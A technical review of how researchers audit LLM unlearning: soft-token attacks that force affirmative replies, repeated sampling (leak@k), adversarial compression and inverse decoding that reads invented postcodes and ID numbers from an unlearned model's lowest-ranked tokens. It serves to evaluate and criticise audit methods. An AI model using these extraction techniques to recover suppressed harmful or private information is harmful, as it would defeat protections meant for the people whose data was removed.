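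Schwinn and colleagues tuned universal soft tokens on a quarter of the questions and tested them on the rest. At best, the model answered 12 of the 42 held-out questions (28.6%), close to the 30.9% they got without holding any questions out. The unlearned model had answered only two of the 55 questions when asked plainly. The soft tokens therefore seem to change how the model responds to Harry Potter questions in general.

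However, 28.6% is the highest of twelve results, which range down to 7.1%. The twelve settings differ in the number of soft tokens, the share of questions held out and whether the auditor read every layer. Choosing the best setting by its score on the held-out questions partly defeats the purpose of holding them out, so a stricter test would use a third group of questions to choose it. With ordinary replies only, the best setting reached 23.8%, or 10 questions. When the researchers tuned on half the questions, the best result was 17.9%, or 5 of 28.

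Held-out questions also need to be independent of the ones used for tuning, which is harder to arrange than it seems. Feng and colleagues took a small model that predates TOFU and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did better on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered, so the questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option. Soft tokens tuned only towards "Sure, the answer is" can't learn such patterns from the answers, so held-out questions work best when combined with this tuning target.

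Auditors can hold out wordings as well as facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* used new paraphrases to test models that matched a retrained model on the wordings used during unlearning. On average, the models' loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than the level for facts never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. This test needs no soft tokens, and it has a never-learned baseline, which the Harry Potter audit lacks.

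### Twenty attempts against one

Schwinn and colleagues compare the unlearned model's 30.9% with the original model's 34.5% and conclude that the audit brings the unlearned model close to the original. But the original model had one attempt at each question, while the unlearned model had at least 20. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly in each independent attempt, its chance of answering correctly at least once in $m$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$. With $p = 5\%$, the chance is 64% after 20 attempts and over 99% after 100. Attempts during tuning are not independent, since the soft tokens change only slightly from one step to the next, but each change can still produce a different reply.

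With sampling and soft tokens combined, the unlearned model scored 38.2%, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Unlearning can't have added information about Harry Potter that the original model lacked, so the original's score must be well below what it could achieve with the same number of attempts.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help different models. Their score, leak@k, is the expected value of the most revealing of $k$ replies. They draw 200 replies to each question, and if $c$ of them reveal the answer, the chance that $k$ replies chosen from the 200 include at least one of these is

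$$1 - \frac{\binom{200-c}{k}}{\binom{200}{k}}$$

The score is the average over questions. It is more stable than a score based on only $k$ replies because it uses all 200 replies. The table shows the results for the largest TOFU forget set. The auditor asked plain questions without soft tokens, and a second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer.

| Model | 1 reply | 4 replies | 16 replies | 128 replies |
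|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.527 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.386 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.308 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

The retrained model scores higher with four attempts than the original does with one. An auditor who compared models as Schwinn and colleagues did would conclude that the retrained model had recovered everything about these authors, even though it had never seen them. Only comparisons within a column are fair, and there the unlearned model scores above the retrained one.

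The number of attempts also means little without the decoding settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the most probable tokens, drawing more replies barely raised the scores, because the replies were nearly identical.

### What remains of the Harry Potter result

No retrained model exists for Harry Potter, so nobody knows how many of the 55 questions a model could answer by guessing. The number is probably low, since the answers include Aragog, Hogsmeade and Quidditch. TOFU's answers are often easier to guess, so the retrained model's high scores there don't imply a high guessing rate here. The sample is small, but even counting only ordinary replies, universal soft tokens raised the number of correct answers from 2 to 14. Together with the results on held-out questions, this is good evidence that the unlearned model retained some facts about Harry Potter and that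 asking each question once failed to reveal them.

The audit can't show how much the model retained. The 95% confidence interval for 17 correct answers out of 55 runs from about 20% to 44%, and it doesn't account for the best setting having been chosen. More importantly, Schwinn and colleagues do not report the original model's score under the same audit, which is the proper comparison.

Repeated sampling found 15 answers and the best universal soft tokens found 17, or 14 in ordinary replies, so the test also does not show that soft tokens find more than sampling. Both methods' figures come from their more successful settings, since the researchers searched for a good sampling temperature. Combining the two methods found 21 answers, perhaps because they reach different facts or just because more attempts help.

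There is also no separate result for the opening without soft tokens. The model continues from the opening, so the words "Yes, Harry's godfather is" may account for part of the gain.

### Word overlap on TOFU

Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on all the authors in TOFU, then made it unlearn two of them, once by gradient ascent and once by gradient difference. They scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, in any order. Plain questions gave 0.28 for gradient ascent and 0.26 for gradient difference. Soft tokens raised both to between 0.49 and 0.54, and universal ones reached 0.52 on held-out questions. The paper defines the score as the minimum over several replies, presumably a mistake for the maximum, since more attempts could never raise a minimum.

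These figures are much weaker evidence than the names from Harry Potter. In *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025), retrained models appear to score between 0.39 and 0.43 on forgotten TOFU questions without any soft tokens. Those are ROUGE-L scores, and ROUGE-1 scores would usually be at least as high because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. Wrong answers can score well by repeating the question. For example, a retrained model of Reisizadeh and colleagues named the wrong author in a sentence with ten of the correct answer's thirteen words. An unlearned model that scores 0.28 does worse than one that never learned the facts, probably because unlearning damaged its ability to write a normal answer. The affirmative opening may restore that ability, which would explain much of the rise even if the model retained none of the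 facts. Taking the best of several replies could account for some of the rest.

### Later versions of the audit

In 2025, Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tuned soft tokens without using the answers. They used a similar affirmative opening and scored greedy replies by word overlap. On the unlearned Harry Potter model, the soft tokens raised the score from 0.568 to 0.713, a smaller gain than the role-play instruction produced. The researchers had kept only questions that exactly one of the two models, original or unlearned, answered correctly. The original answered nearly all of these correctly, so the unlearned model's starting score of 0.568 comes mostly from wrong answers.

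On the smallest TOFU forget set, where Schwinn and colleagues had found a large rise, soft tokens lowered the score from 0.503 to 0.434 after gradient ascent and from 0.525 to 0.488 after gradient difference. These results come from only 16 questions, reworded to have short answers. Soft tokens also lowered the score for nine of the twelve unlearned versions of Llama 3 that had to forget famous people. They helped most where unlearning had left the model refusing to answer or badly damaged. After refusal training on 30 people, for example, the score rose from 0.456 to 0.664. The falls elsewhere suggest that the advantage seen in 2024 depends partly on counting many attempts, although the different questions and scoring could also explain them.

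In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tuned universal inputs so that they could attribute success to knowledge in the model and not to an input that forces a particular answer. They also audited the original model, whose accuracy on the biology questions from WMDP rose only from 70% to 75% under the best of five audits that change the prompt, and to 71% under the best of six that change embeddings, activations or weights. These audited scores are a fairer ceiling for the unlearned models than the original model's accuracy when asked each question plainly. However, the tuning relied on known answers to multiple-choice questions.

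In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) apply a related audit to models that process images as well as text. Their auditor tunes a single small pixel change on some examples and tests it on others. An affirmative reply counts as a success only if it contains the correct answer. They also call for testing on retained data and reporting how many queries the auditor used.

None of these studies tunes soft tokens on a retrained model without using the answer. TOFU would make the experiment practical. An auditor could give the original, unlearned and retrained models the same openings, held-out questions and number of attempts. If the retrained model's score also rose to about 0.5, the TOFU scores from 2024 would not be evidence of retained information.

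## Auditors who tune the input embeddings towards a known answer

Chen and colleagues gave their auditor the answer and tuned soft tokens until the model reproduced it, whereas Schwinn and colleagues had tuned them towards an affirmative opening and let the model supply the answer. Chen and colleagues released a preprint in February 2025 and published the paper that November in *Findings of EMNLP*. Unlike the earlier audit, their study included a control model that had not been trained on the facts in question. The auditor got this model to produce the answers about as easily as the others.

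Because the auditor already has the answer, this audit measures how much effort it takes to make the model produce it. If the model still holds part of the answer, the tuned embeddings (soft tokens) have less to supply, so the auditor might expect to need fewer of them.

### Three auditors

The preprint defines three auditors. Each receives an unlearned model $f_u$, the sentences $X_c$ that it should have forgotten, and whatever else the auditor knows, written as $aux$. An oracle auditor always gives the right verdict on whether the sentences were part of the training data:

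$$a = A_o(f_u,\ X_c = D_{forget},\ aux), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

Chen and colleagues consider the oracle unrealistic in many situations. Exact unlearning is an exception, because an auditor who knows what data went into the model can look the sentences up.

A realistic auditor has no such knowledge and returns a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = A_u(f_u,\ X_c = D_{forget},\ aux = \emptyset)$$

This is the position of someone who removes information from a model that another organisation built, for example to prevent harmful replies.

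The soft-token auditor also has the original model, $f_{ft}$:

$$s = A_{STA}(f_u,\ X_c = D_{forget},\ aux = \{f_{ft}\})$$

For a question $x_p$ with the known answer $c$, this auditor tunes the soft tokens $x_s$ to maximise

$$P(c \mid embed(x_p) \oplus embed(x_s))$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two sequences of vectors. The unlearning counts as effective if the answer is harder to elicit from the unlearned model than from the original one.

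The oracle determines whether text was in the training data, whereas an unlearning audit tests whether the model still retains it. After approximate unlearning, the forgotten sentences are still part of the model's training history, so a literal oracle would report them even if no trace of them remained in the model. In 2022, Thudi and colleagues raised the related difficulty that training with and without a record can lead to the same final model.

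The soft-token auditor's criterion is closer to the purpose of unlearning, but it is loose. A model that had lost a tenth of the information could pass, since its answers would be slightly harder to elicit than before. To judge how much harder eliciting them should be, the auditor needs to compare the model with one that never learned the information.

### Three soft tokens for every model

Chen and colleagues ran the TOFU test on two open models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on the benchmark and applied seven unlearning methods to the largest forget set. The auditor placed soft tokens after each question, initialized them with the embeddings of random ordinary tokens, and tuned them for up to 3,000 steps. If the model still didn't produce the answer, the auditor doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The table gives the average number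 of soft tokens needed for each model over five runs per question, with standard deviations. The base model is Llama without fine-tuning on TOFU.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Original model | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| Refusal training | 3.40 ± 3.20 | 3.33 ± 3.09 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.34 ± 3.97 | 3.21 ± 3.87 |
| Gradient difference | 3.06 ± 3.34 | 3.11 ± 3.40 |
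| KL penalty | 3.08 ± 3.31 | 3.12 ± 3.17 |
| NPO | 3.11 ± 3.27 | 3.12 ± 3.27 |
| NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 ± 3.24 | 3.16 ± 3.16 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 3.23 ± 3.62 | 3.24 ± 3.57 |

All eighteen averages lie between 2.95 and 3.40, including those for the base models. Llama 2 is older than TOFU, so its base version can't have learned about the invented authors, yet the auditor needed only 0.12 more soft tokens for it than for the model trained on the answers. With Llama 3, the auditor needed slightly fewer for the base model. The similar averages for the original and unlearned models therefore don't show that the seven unlearning methods failed, because this auditor gets about the same result whether or not a model has learned the answers.

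### The Harry Potter comparison

The test on the Harry Potter model provides less evidence because it departs from the paper's own definition, which requires a comparison with the original model, Llama 2. Chen and colleagues left out Llama 2's results because it had generated 20 of the question-and-answer pairs in the test. Their table instead compares the unlearned Llama 2 with Llama 3, a different model that had not undergone unlearning. Llama 3 needed 5.61 soft tokens on average.

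The unlearned model needed 4.63 soft tokens with the prompt format from its web page, 6.50 when two line breaks followed the prompt, and 4.12 in the chat format. The researchers noticed that its replies often began with two line breaks, and they suspect that the unlearning had overfitted to that layout. In the chat format, soft tokens were unnecessary, since paraphrasing the prompts by hand was enough to make the model reveal all the information.

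Three difficult prompts also inflate the averages, because they needed 16 soft tokens. Without these prompts, the average in the chat format falls from 4.12 to 1.61. Chen and colleagues conclude that the Harry Potter model is not a good benchmark for unlearning despite its popularity.

### An answer carried by the prompt

Prompt tuning, a common technique for adapting a model to a task without changing its weights, explains the TOFU result. Developers train a few soft tokens on many examples of the task and put them in front of every input. The soft-token auditor instead trains a fresh set for each answer. In effect, the auditor adds a small component to the model and trains it to produce one sentence, so it is unsurprising that the model produces that sentence.

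To test how far this goes, Chen and colleagues tuned soft tokens, without a question before them, towards strings of characters drawn at random from 94 letters, digits and symbols. One soft token was enough to make a model output 150 such characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Both lengths worked for all five strings tried, though some needed restarts, up to ten for a single string. The researchers stopped at ten soft tokens and 400 characters because of the computation required, so these figures are not upper limits.

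No model had learned these strings. The chance of guessing a 150-character string is about 1 in $10^{296}$, so the string must have come from the soft token.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows that a single embedding has room for a random string of 150 or 400 characters. Each character, chosen at random from 94, carries $\log_2 94 \approx 6.55$ bits, so 150 characters hold about 983 bits and 400 hold about 2,620. An embedding in either Llama model consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it can hold 65,536 bits, more than 66 times what the shorter string needs.

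A model can't use all of that room. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much it can use. They tuned a single vector for each text while keeping the model's weights fixed, and looked for the longest text that the model could then reproduce. If the vector has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the length $L$ can't exceed

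$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, the limit is about 3,860 tokens. The measured lengths were shorter, but still very long for a single vector. The last column gives the average number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about random words.

| Model | Longest book passage | Longest string of random words | Information supplied by one vector |
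|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens | 501 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens | 3,383 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The largest model used only 4,541 of the vector's 65,536 bits (about 7%), but that is still more than four times the content of a 150-character random string. The amount grew with model size, which supports Chen and colleagues' expectation that their result will hold for models larger than the two they tested. It also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, so an auditor who uses sixteen soft tokens instead of one can fit far more information into the prompt.

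These lengths rest on a lenient criterion. Kuratov and colleagues accepted a text if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens at each step. When a model writes freely, one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,568 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The model predicted 99.96% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text, but an average of 40% when it wrote the passage by itself.

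They then lengthened the text one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer write all of it without error. By this stricter standard, one vector was still enough for the model to reproduce 1,438 tokens on average, or 1,697 with a variant of the tuning method. A single vector's ability to make the model reproduce long text, which makes false positives possible, therefore does not depend on the lenient criterion.

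### Why the averages don't show that the models are equal

For each pair of models with the same architecture, Chen and colleagues ran Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. The lowest p-value on TOFU was 0.509, from comparing the original Llama 2 with the version that had refusal training. They conclude that there is too little evidence to say that unlearning made the answers harder to elicit. That is correct, but a high p-value doesn't show that there is no difference, as with TOFU's forget quality.

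The two published averages differ by 0.45 soft tokens. With the published standard deviations, a p-value of 0.509 corresponds to about 46 observations per model and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.9 to 1.8, which is wide when the averages are around three. The forget set has 400 questions, and the same averages and standard deviations over 400 independent observations per model would have given a p-value of about 0.05. To support a claim that the models are equivalent, an auditor would have to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then show that the data exclude anything larger.

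Doubling the number of soft tokens also makes the measure coarse. If the auditor starts with one, the only possible scores are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A model that produces the answer after 200 steps gets the same score as one that takes 2,900. The scores also depend heavily on the step limit. When the researchers raised it to 10,000, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. An average of three may reflect how often the search hit the step limit more than what the models retained.

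Questions also differ greatly in difficulty, which is why the standard deviations are as large as the averages. Since every model was tested on the same questions, comparing the models question by question would remove much of this variation. Welch's test instead treats the results as if they came from unrelated sets of questions.

Even a statistically significant difference would not have made the audit reliable. Llama 2 needed 3.40 soft tokens after refusal training and 3.07 without any training on TOFU. If that gap is real, the answers were harder to extract from a model that had once learned them than from one that never had. The extra effort would reflect training against the answer, and an auditor who took it as a sign that the information was gone could pass a model that still held it. The experiment with random strings doesn't depend on the t-tests, since a single success proves that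 soft tokens can supply a text.

### Steps, loss and the tuned vectors

A finer measure of effort might still separate the models. Kuratov and colleagues found that a text's length does not determine whether it fits into a vector. What matters is its cross-entropy, the total number of bits by which the model fails to predict it. They define the information gain from the vector as

$$C_H = H_{LM} - H_{LM+[mem]}$$

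where $H_{LM}$ is the text's cross-entropy without the vector and $H_{LM+[mem]}$ is its cross-entropy with it. Each model has a threshold. Below it, the model reproduced texts perfectly. Above it, the vector removed roughly the same number of bits from every text and left the rest.

TOFU's answers must lie far below the threshold. In the experiments of Tarasov and colleagues, 1,438 tokens of book text amounted to about 4,390 bits, or three bits per token. At that rate, a 40-token answer holds about 120 bits, and one vector has room for more than thirty such answers. One soft token is therefore enough whether a model lacks all 120 bits or only ten of them, so counting soft tokens is too coarse to detect the difference.

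The loss is more sensitive, and an auditor who knows the answer can calculate $H_{LM}$ from the plain question, without any tuning. Tuning could reveal more where unlearning has made an answer improbable without removing it. A small change to the input might then restore the answer, whereas a model that never learned it would need the soft token to supply most of the 120 bits. If so, the loss should fall faster during tuning in the model that retains the answer. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of steps or how the loss changed, so their results neither confirm this nor rule it out.

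A finding by Kuratov and colleagues gives reason for doubt. They compared passages from old books, which were probably in the models' pretraining data, with fan fiction that appeared online after the models' release. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of either, and the information gain was 4,866 bits for the books and 4,769 for the fan fiction. Earlier exposure seems to have made no difference. But a model may not have memorised a book in its pretraining data, whereas fine-tuning on TOFU brings a model close to reproducing the answers word for word. The comparison may therefore have little bearing on TOFU.

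Chen and colleagues also looked for a difference in the soft tokens themselves. For the TOFU answers that had needed only one soft token, they trained a classifier to tell the vectors tuned on base models from those tuned on original models. The classifier could fit its training examples, but it did not clearly assign vectors from unlearned models to either group.

Tarasov and colleagues report that two tuning runs can start from the same point and reach equally good vectors that are far apart and almost at right angles. If many different vectors produce the same text, there may be no typical vector for an answer that a model already holds. The auditor's vectors also started from random tokens, which would scatter them further.

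A different check would test whether the model can use the fact. When Tarasov and colleagues put a tuned vector in front of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell moderately, even though the model also had the vector's original text in ordinary words. When the model had to write its answers, its performance collapsed almost completely. Blocking the vector's influence in the early layers restored the model's abilities. The vector apparently makes the model output a sequence of words without giving it information it can apply elsewhere.

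An auditor could keep the tuned soft tokens in place and ask about the same fact in another way. For instance, after tuning towards "Sirius Black" as Harry's godfather, they could ask who Sirius Black's godson is. The model would need more than the forced name to answer correctly, but a wrong answer would prove little about whether it retains the fact, because the soft tokens may have disrupted it.

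### Tuning with part of the answer, or none of it

A tuned prompt can supply an answer only if it has room to encode the answer and was exposed to it during tuning. Feng and colleagues' estimate of how much 100 ordinary tokens can encode addresses only the first condition. The string behind that estimate came from an earlier audit, which tuned it on fewer than ten questions and tested it on about 1,300. The string had room for most of the answers but no obvious way to acquire them, apart from patterns the questions share. The audit by Chen and colleagues meets both conditions, because the soft tokens have room for the answer and the loss measures how well the model reproduces it.

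Schwinn and colleagues' soft tokens have just as much capacity, but their loss includes only the opening. So the results from TOFU and the random strings show only that an auditor's success in tuning a model towards a known answer doesn't establish that the model retained it. They don't explain how a model could name Hagrid's spider after tuning on other questions towards openings that don't mention it. Chen and colleagues based their auditor on Schwinn and colleagues' method but did not test a version tuned without the answer.

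Schwinn and colleagues did not report the original Llama 2's score under their audit, but *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports scores for both the original and the unlearned model under a similar one. That audit forced affirmative replies without using any information about the true answers. It drew out 57% of the Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. Some of the 50% may be lucky guesses, but unlearning reduced the score by only seven percentage points. Unlearning also made the correct answers less probable, but they remained more probable than wrong ones.

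An auditor who knows the answer can also leave part of it out of the tuning. If the answer is the postcode N5J2E7, the auditor could tune soft tokens until the model writes "N5J" and then let it continue. Only the continuation counts as evidence, because the tuning supplies the first half. The remaining digit, letter and digit allow 2,600 combinations, so a model without the information would have about one chance in 2,600 of completing the postcode at the first attempt.

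Feng and colleagues recommend that audits disclose an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information the auditor may put into the model. They admit that measures such as counting bits are rough, but the calculation is simple in the postcode example. The whole postcode carries 24 bits, the auditor injects about 13, and the audit tests for the other 11.

### What the paper means by a strong auditor

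The preprint concludes that soft tokens "cannot reliably distinguish between base, fine-tuned, and unlearned models". The published abstract is more cautious. It says that soft tokens "can be an inadequate tool" and that, in "a strong auditor setting", they can elicit any information. It also calls for care in using them for audits rather than rejecting them altogether. The title, *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, omits these qualifications.

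The abstract does not define a strong auditor. The preprint formally defines an oracle, a realistic auditor and a soft-token auditor, but none of them is labelled "strong" or "weak". The preprint comes closest to listing what a strong auditor needs in its ethics statement, where Chen and colleagues write that someone with full access to a model and enough computing power can elicit any text from it if they already know the text. They add that partial knowledge might be enough, which could let a user recover harmful information, but they do not test this.

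In the experiments, the auditor had access to the embeddings, the gradients and the complete answer, and could run thousands of optimisation steps. A success could be a false positive because the auditor already had the answer.

Chen and colleagues point out that the same caution applies to tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. If soft tokens force a model to output a dangerous instruction that the tester already had, the output does not show that the instruction was stored in the model.

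### Discrete tokens

An auditor can limit how much information a prompt carries by building it from discrete tokens in the model's vocabulary instead of freely adjustable vectors. Greedy coordinate gradient, a widely used method, searches for a suffix by swapping these tokens one at a time, using gradients to guide the choice. Only a strong auditor can run this search, but anyone who can prompt the model can use the resulting suffix.

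Chen and colleagues expect discrete suffixes to be worse than soft tokens at eliciting a given text, and suggest that this might make the suffixes better suited to audits. Their reservation is that tuning a suffix takes a lot of computation, so researchers often tune it only towards the beginning of a reply and hope that the model continues. It is unclear whether that would bring out a specific forgotten passage. However, tuning only towards the beginning keeps the answer out of the tuning, which is an advantage in an audit. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, use adversarial suffixes to look for knowledge that an unlearned model reveals only indirectly.

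A discrete token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, about a three-hundredth of what Kuratov and colleagues measured for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B. One token therefore can't supply a random 24-bit postcode, though two could in principle. A random string of 150 characters would need at least 66 tokens.

Tuning towards a known answer can therefore be informative if the prompt is too short to contain it. The adversarial compression ratio uses this idea. For a text $y$ and a model $M$, Feng and colleagues give it as

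$$ACR(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt of discrete tokens that makes the model produce $y$ under greedy decoding. A model that has memorised a text should need only a short prompt for it, which makes the ratio high. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, the Harry Potter model could still produce nearly as much of the text from short prompts as it could before unlearning.

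A ratio above one does not by itself prove that the model retains the answer. If a 40-token answer holds only 120 bits, eight discrete tokens can encode it, so a ratio of five is possible in principle even for a model that never learned the answer. Searches are unlikely to find such efficient prompts in practice, but only the same search on a retrained model would show what ratio to expect.

Feng and colleagues recommend memorisation tests of this kind as a strict standard. By this measure, unlearning has failed if the model still passes a test afterwards, but a negative result is inconclusive. Their experiments show that the choice of task also matters. A tuned string of discrete tokens brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as the model's answer, but only to 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote.

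The search for short prompts gave similarly inconsistent results on 100 questions from each WMDP subject. When the model only had to rank the correct letter above the other three, unlearning with RMU or NPO made little difference. When the correct letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both methods sharply reduced the success rate. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate for biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the rate before unlearning. NPO is unlikely to have taught the model any biology, so the length of the shortest prompt must depend on something besides the knowledge that remains.

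## Auditors who read the output probabilities: recovering fictitious private data

An auditor who tunes the input to recover a fact risks putting that fact into the input. In August 2026, Hu and colleagues avoided this risk by using ordinary text as input and reading the logits. For several unlearning methods, they found the facts the model was supposed to forget at the very bottom of its ranking of possible next tokens.

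### Four hundred invented people

Hu and colleagues invented their 400 people because privacy law prevents researchers from publishing real records of this kind. They paired each of 20 first names with each of 20 last names and gave each person a year of birth between 1975 and 2005, one of eight blood types, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Nobody can work out one person's number from another's. The dataset has four wordings of every question, for a total of 6,400 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers trained the open model DeepSeek-7B on these pairs and repeated the main tests on another open model, Qwen3-8B.

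Each test removes one attribute. The forget set covers 20 people, one for each first name, when the attribute is birth year or blood type, and five people when it is postcode or insurance number. The retain set holds the same attribute for ten other people with each of those first names, so an unlearning method has to remove Taylor Zimmerman's postcode without removing other Taylors' postcodes. Hu and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, refusal training and NPO.

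Their "forget quality" is the average error of the answers. For a postcode, the error is the share of the six characters that are wrong. For a birth year, it is the distance from the true year divided by 20, capped at 1. If a reply contains no valid postcode, the scoring program substitutes a random one.

The auditor has the unlearned model, the retain set and the name of the unlearning method. They also have each question, its answer with the fact blanked out, and the fact's format. The rules allow them to examine or change anything in the model, but the main tests use only its logits.

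### Why the least likely character can be the right one

Gradient ascent lowers $\log p(t)$, the log-probability of each correct token $t$. Its effect on that token's own logit $z_t$ depends on the derivative

$$\frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p(t)$$

This is close to zero while the model gives the token a high probability and approaches one as the token becomes improbable. The downward push is therefore strongest when the model has already stopped giving the answer. The objective does not stop this push at the probability that a model without the information would assign, so the correct character can become less probable than all the wrong ones. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the objective does not explicitly change the distances between the other tokens' logits. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds, more generally, that gradient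 ascent is not the inverse of the original training.

Suppose a model with no information about a digit gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%. If an unlearned model gives one digit a probability of one in a million and divides the rest among the other nine, its reply will be wrong, but anyone who reads the ten probabilities can see which digit the unlearning targeted. There is evidence of such over-suppression on TOFU too. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that a retrained model gave the informative tokens in forgotten answers a probability of about 0.4, and that gradient ascent tended to push that probability too low on the two smaller forget sets.

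Hu and colleagues recover the fact with restricted inverse greedy decoding. At each step, the auditor chooses

$$v_t = \arg\min_{v \in \tilde{V}_t} p(v \mid q, v_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the question followed by the incomplete answer, $v_{<t}$ are the characters chosen so far and $\tilde{V}_t$ is the set of permitted characters. For a postcode, these are letters in the first, third and fifth positions and digits in the others. The restriction is essential, because the least likely token in a vocabulary of many thousands would probably be an irrelevant fragment of text. For blood types, the auditor computes the probability of all eight and picks the lowest.

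Refusal training needs the opposite rule, since it makes a refusal more likely without directly lowering the probability of the old answer. The auditor uses restricted greedy decoding, which takes the most likely permitted character. Because "I don't know" is not permitted, the model outputs its next-best answer.

### One postcode and three ways of decoding

The table shows what happened to Zimmerman's postcode, N5J2E7.

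| Unlearning method | Ordinary reply | Most likely permitted characters | Least likely permitted characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | A run of eights | X8X8X8 | G5J2E7 |
| Gradient difference | A run of zeros | A8A6P1 | N5J2E7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 7766667888… | J7B1B1 | N5J2E7 |
| Refusal training | "I'm not familiar with that topic." | N5J2E3 | R3R9P3 |
| NPO | J2M1N4 | J2M1N4 | N3N3P2 |

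For each of the first four methods, one rule recovered at least five of the six characters and the other recovered none. An auditor who tried only the usual greedy rule would have concluded that the three methods based on gradient ascent had removed the postcode. After plain gradient ascent, picking from the bottom of the ranking gave the wrong first letter but the correct next five characters, so the later characters stayed at the bottom even after an incorrect start.

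In one published example, an auditor could read all nine digits of Emma Brown's insurance number from the least likely digits after each of the three methods based on gradient ascent, and from the most likely digits after refusal training. A blind guess has one chance in a billion of being right.

As described, the method restricts birth years to 2005 or earlier, but the published examples include decoded answers of 2085 and 2073. The software apparently used a looser restriction, which would have helped the auditor less than the one described.

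### Results on the whole forget set

The model that had unlearned postcodes by gradient ascent with a KL penalty had an error of 1.0 when asked normally. Hu and colleagues report recovering nearly 97% of the postcodes with inverse decoding. This figure must refer to characters, since they measure error by character and the forget set has only five postcodes. It matches 29 correct characters out of 30.

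After refusal training, the most likely permitted characters gave these errors:

| Attribute | DeepSeek-7B, ordinary reply | DeepSeek-7B, restricted greedy | Qwen3-8B, ordinary reply | Qwen3-8B, restricted greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

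An error of 0.03 on birth years means the recovered years were off by about seven months on average. Judging by its ordinary errors on postcodes and insurance numbers, DeepSeek must have given away much of the information in reply to plain questions. When a model refuses, the scoring program substitutes a random postcode, which gets about 93% of its characters wrong, so a model that always refused would score close to 0.93. DeepSeek scored 0.47.

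As unlearning with gradient difference continued, inverse decoding recovered the data with less error. The error in ordinary replies rose steadily, so an engineer who checked only those replies would have thought the unlearning was improving.

Inverse decoding failed at some learning rates. At a rate of 0.001, it recovered nothing from the model unlearned with the KL penalty, but that model's accuracy on everyone else's data had dropped almost to zero. Hu and colleagues see a general tension between resisting recovery and keeping the model useful.

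The way they chose settings for their main tests may have made this tension look worse. They picked the configuration with the highest average of forget-set error and accuracy on the remaining data. This rewards error above the level of guessing, a sign of the over-suppression that inverse decoding exploits. Settings chosen to match a retrained model might leave a fainter trace, but they did not test such settings.

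The researchers also tried quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2025 that quantization can restore knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned. On this dataset it had little effect by itself, and at four bits it could make the private data harder to recover. For insurance numbers unlearned with the KL penalty, the error under inverse decoding was 0.11 at full precision and 0.80 at four bits, probably because coarse rounding blurs the small differences at the bottom of the ranking.

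### The retrained control

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on the dataset without the forget set and applied inverse decoding to this retrained model. Its error stayed near chance throughout. It did not change for postcodes or insurance numbers, fell slightly for blood types, and rose slightly for birth years. With 20 people in the forget set, one changed blood type can move the score by 0.05, so small shifts in either direction are expected.

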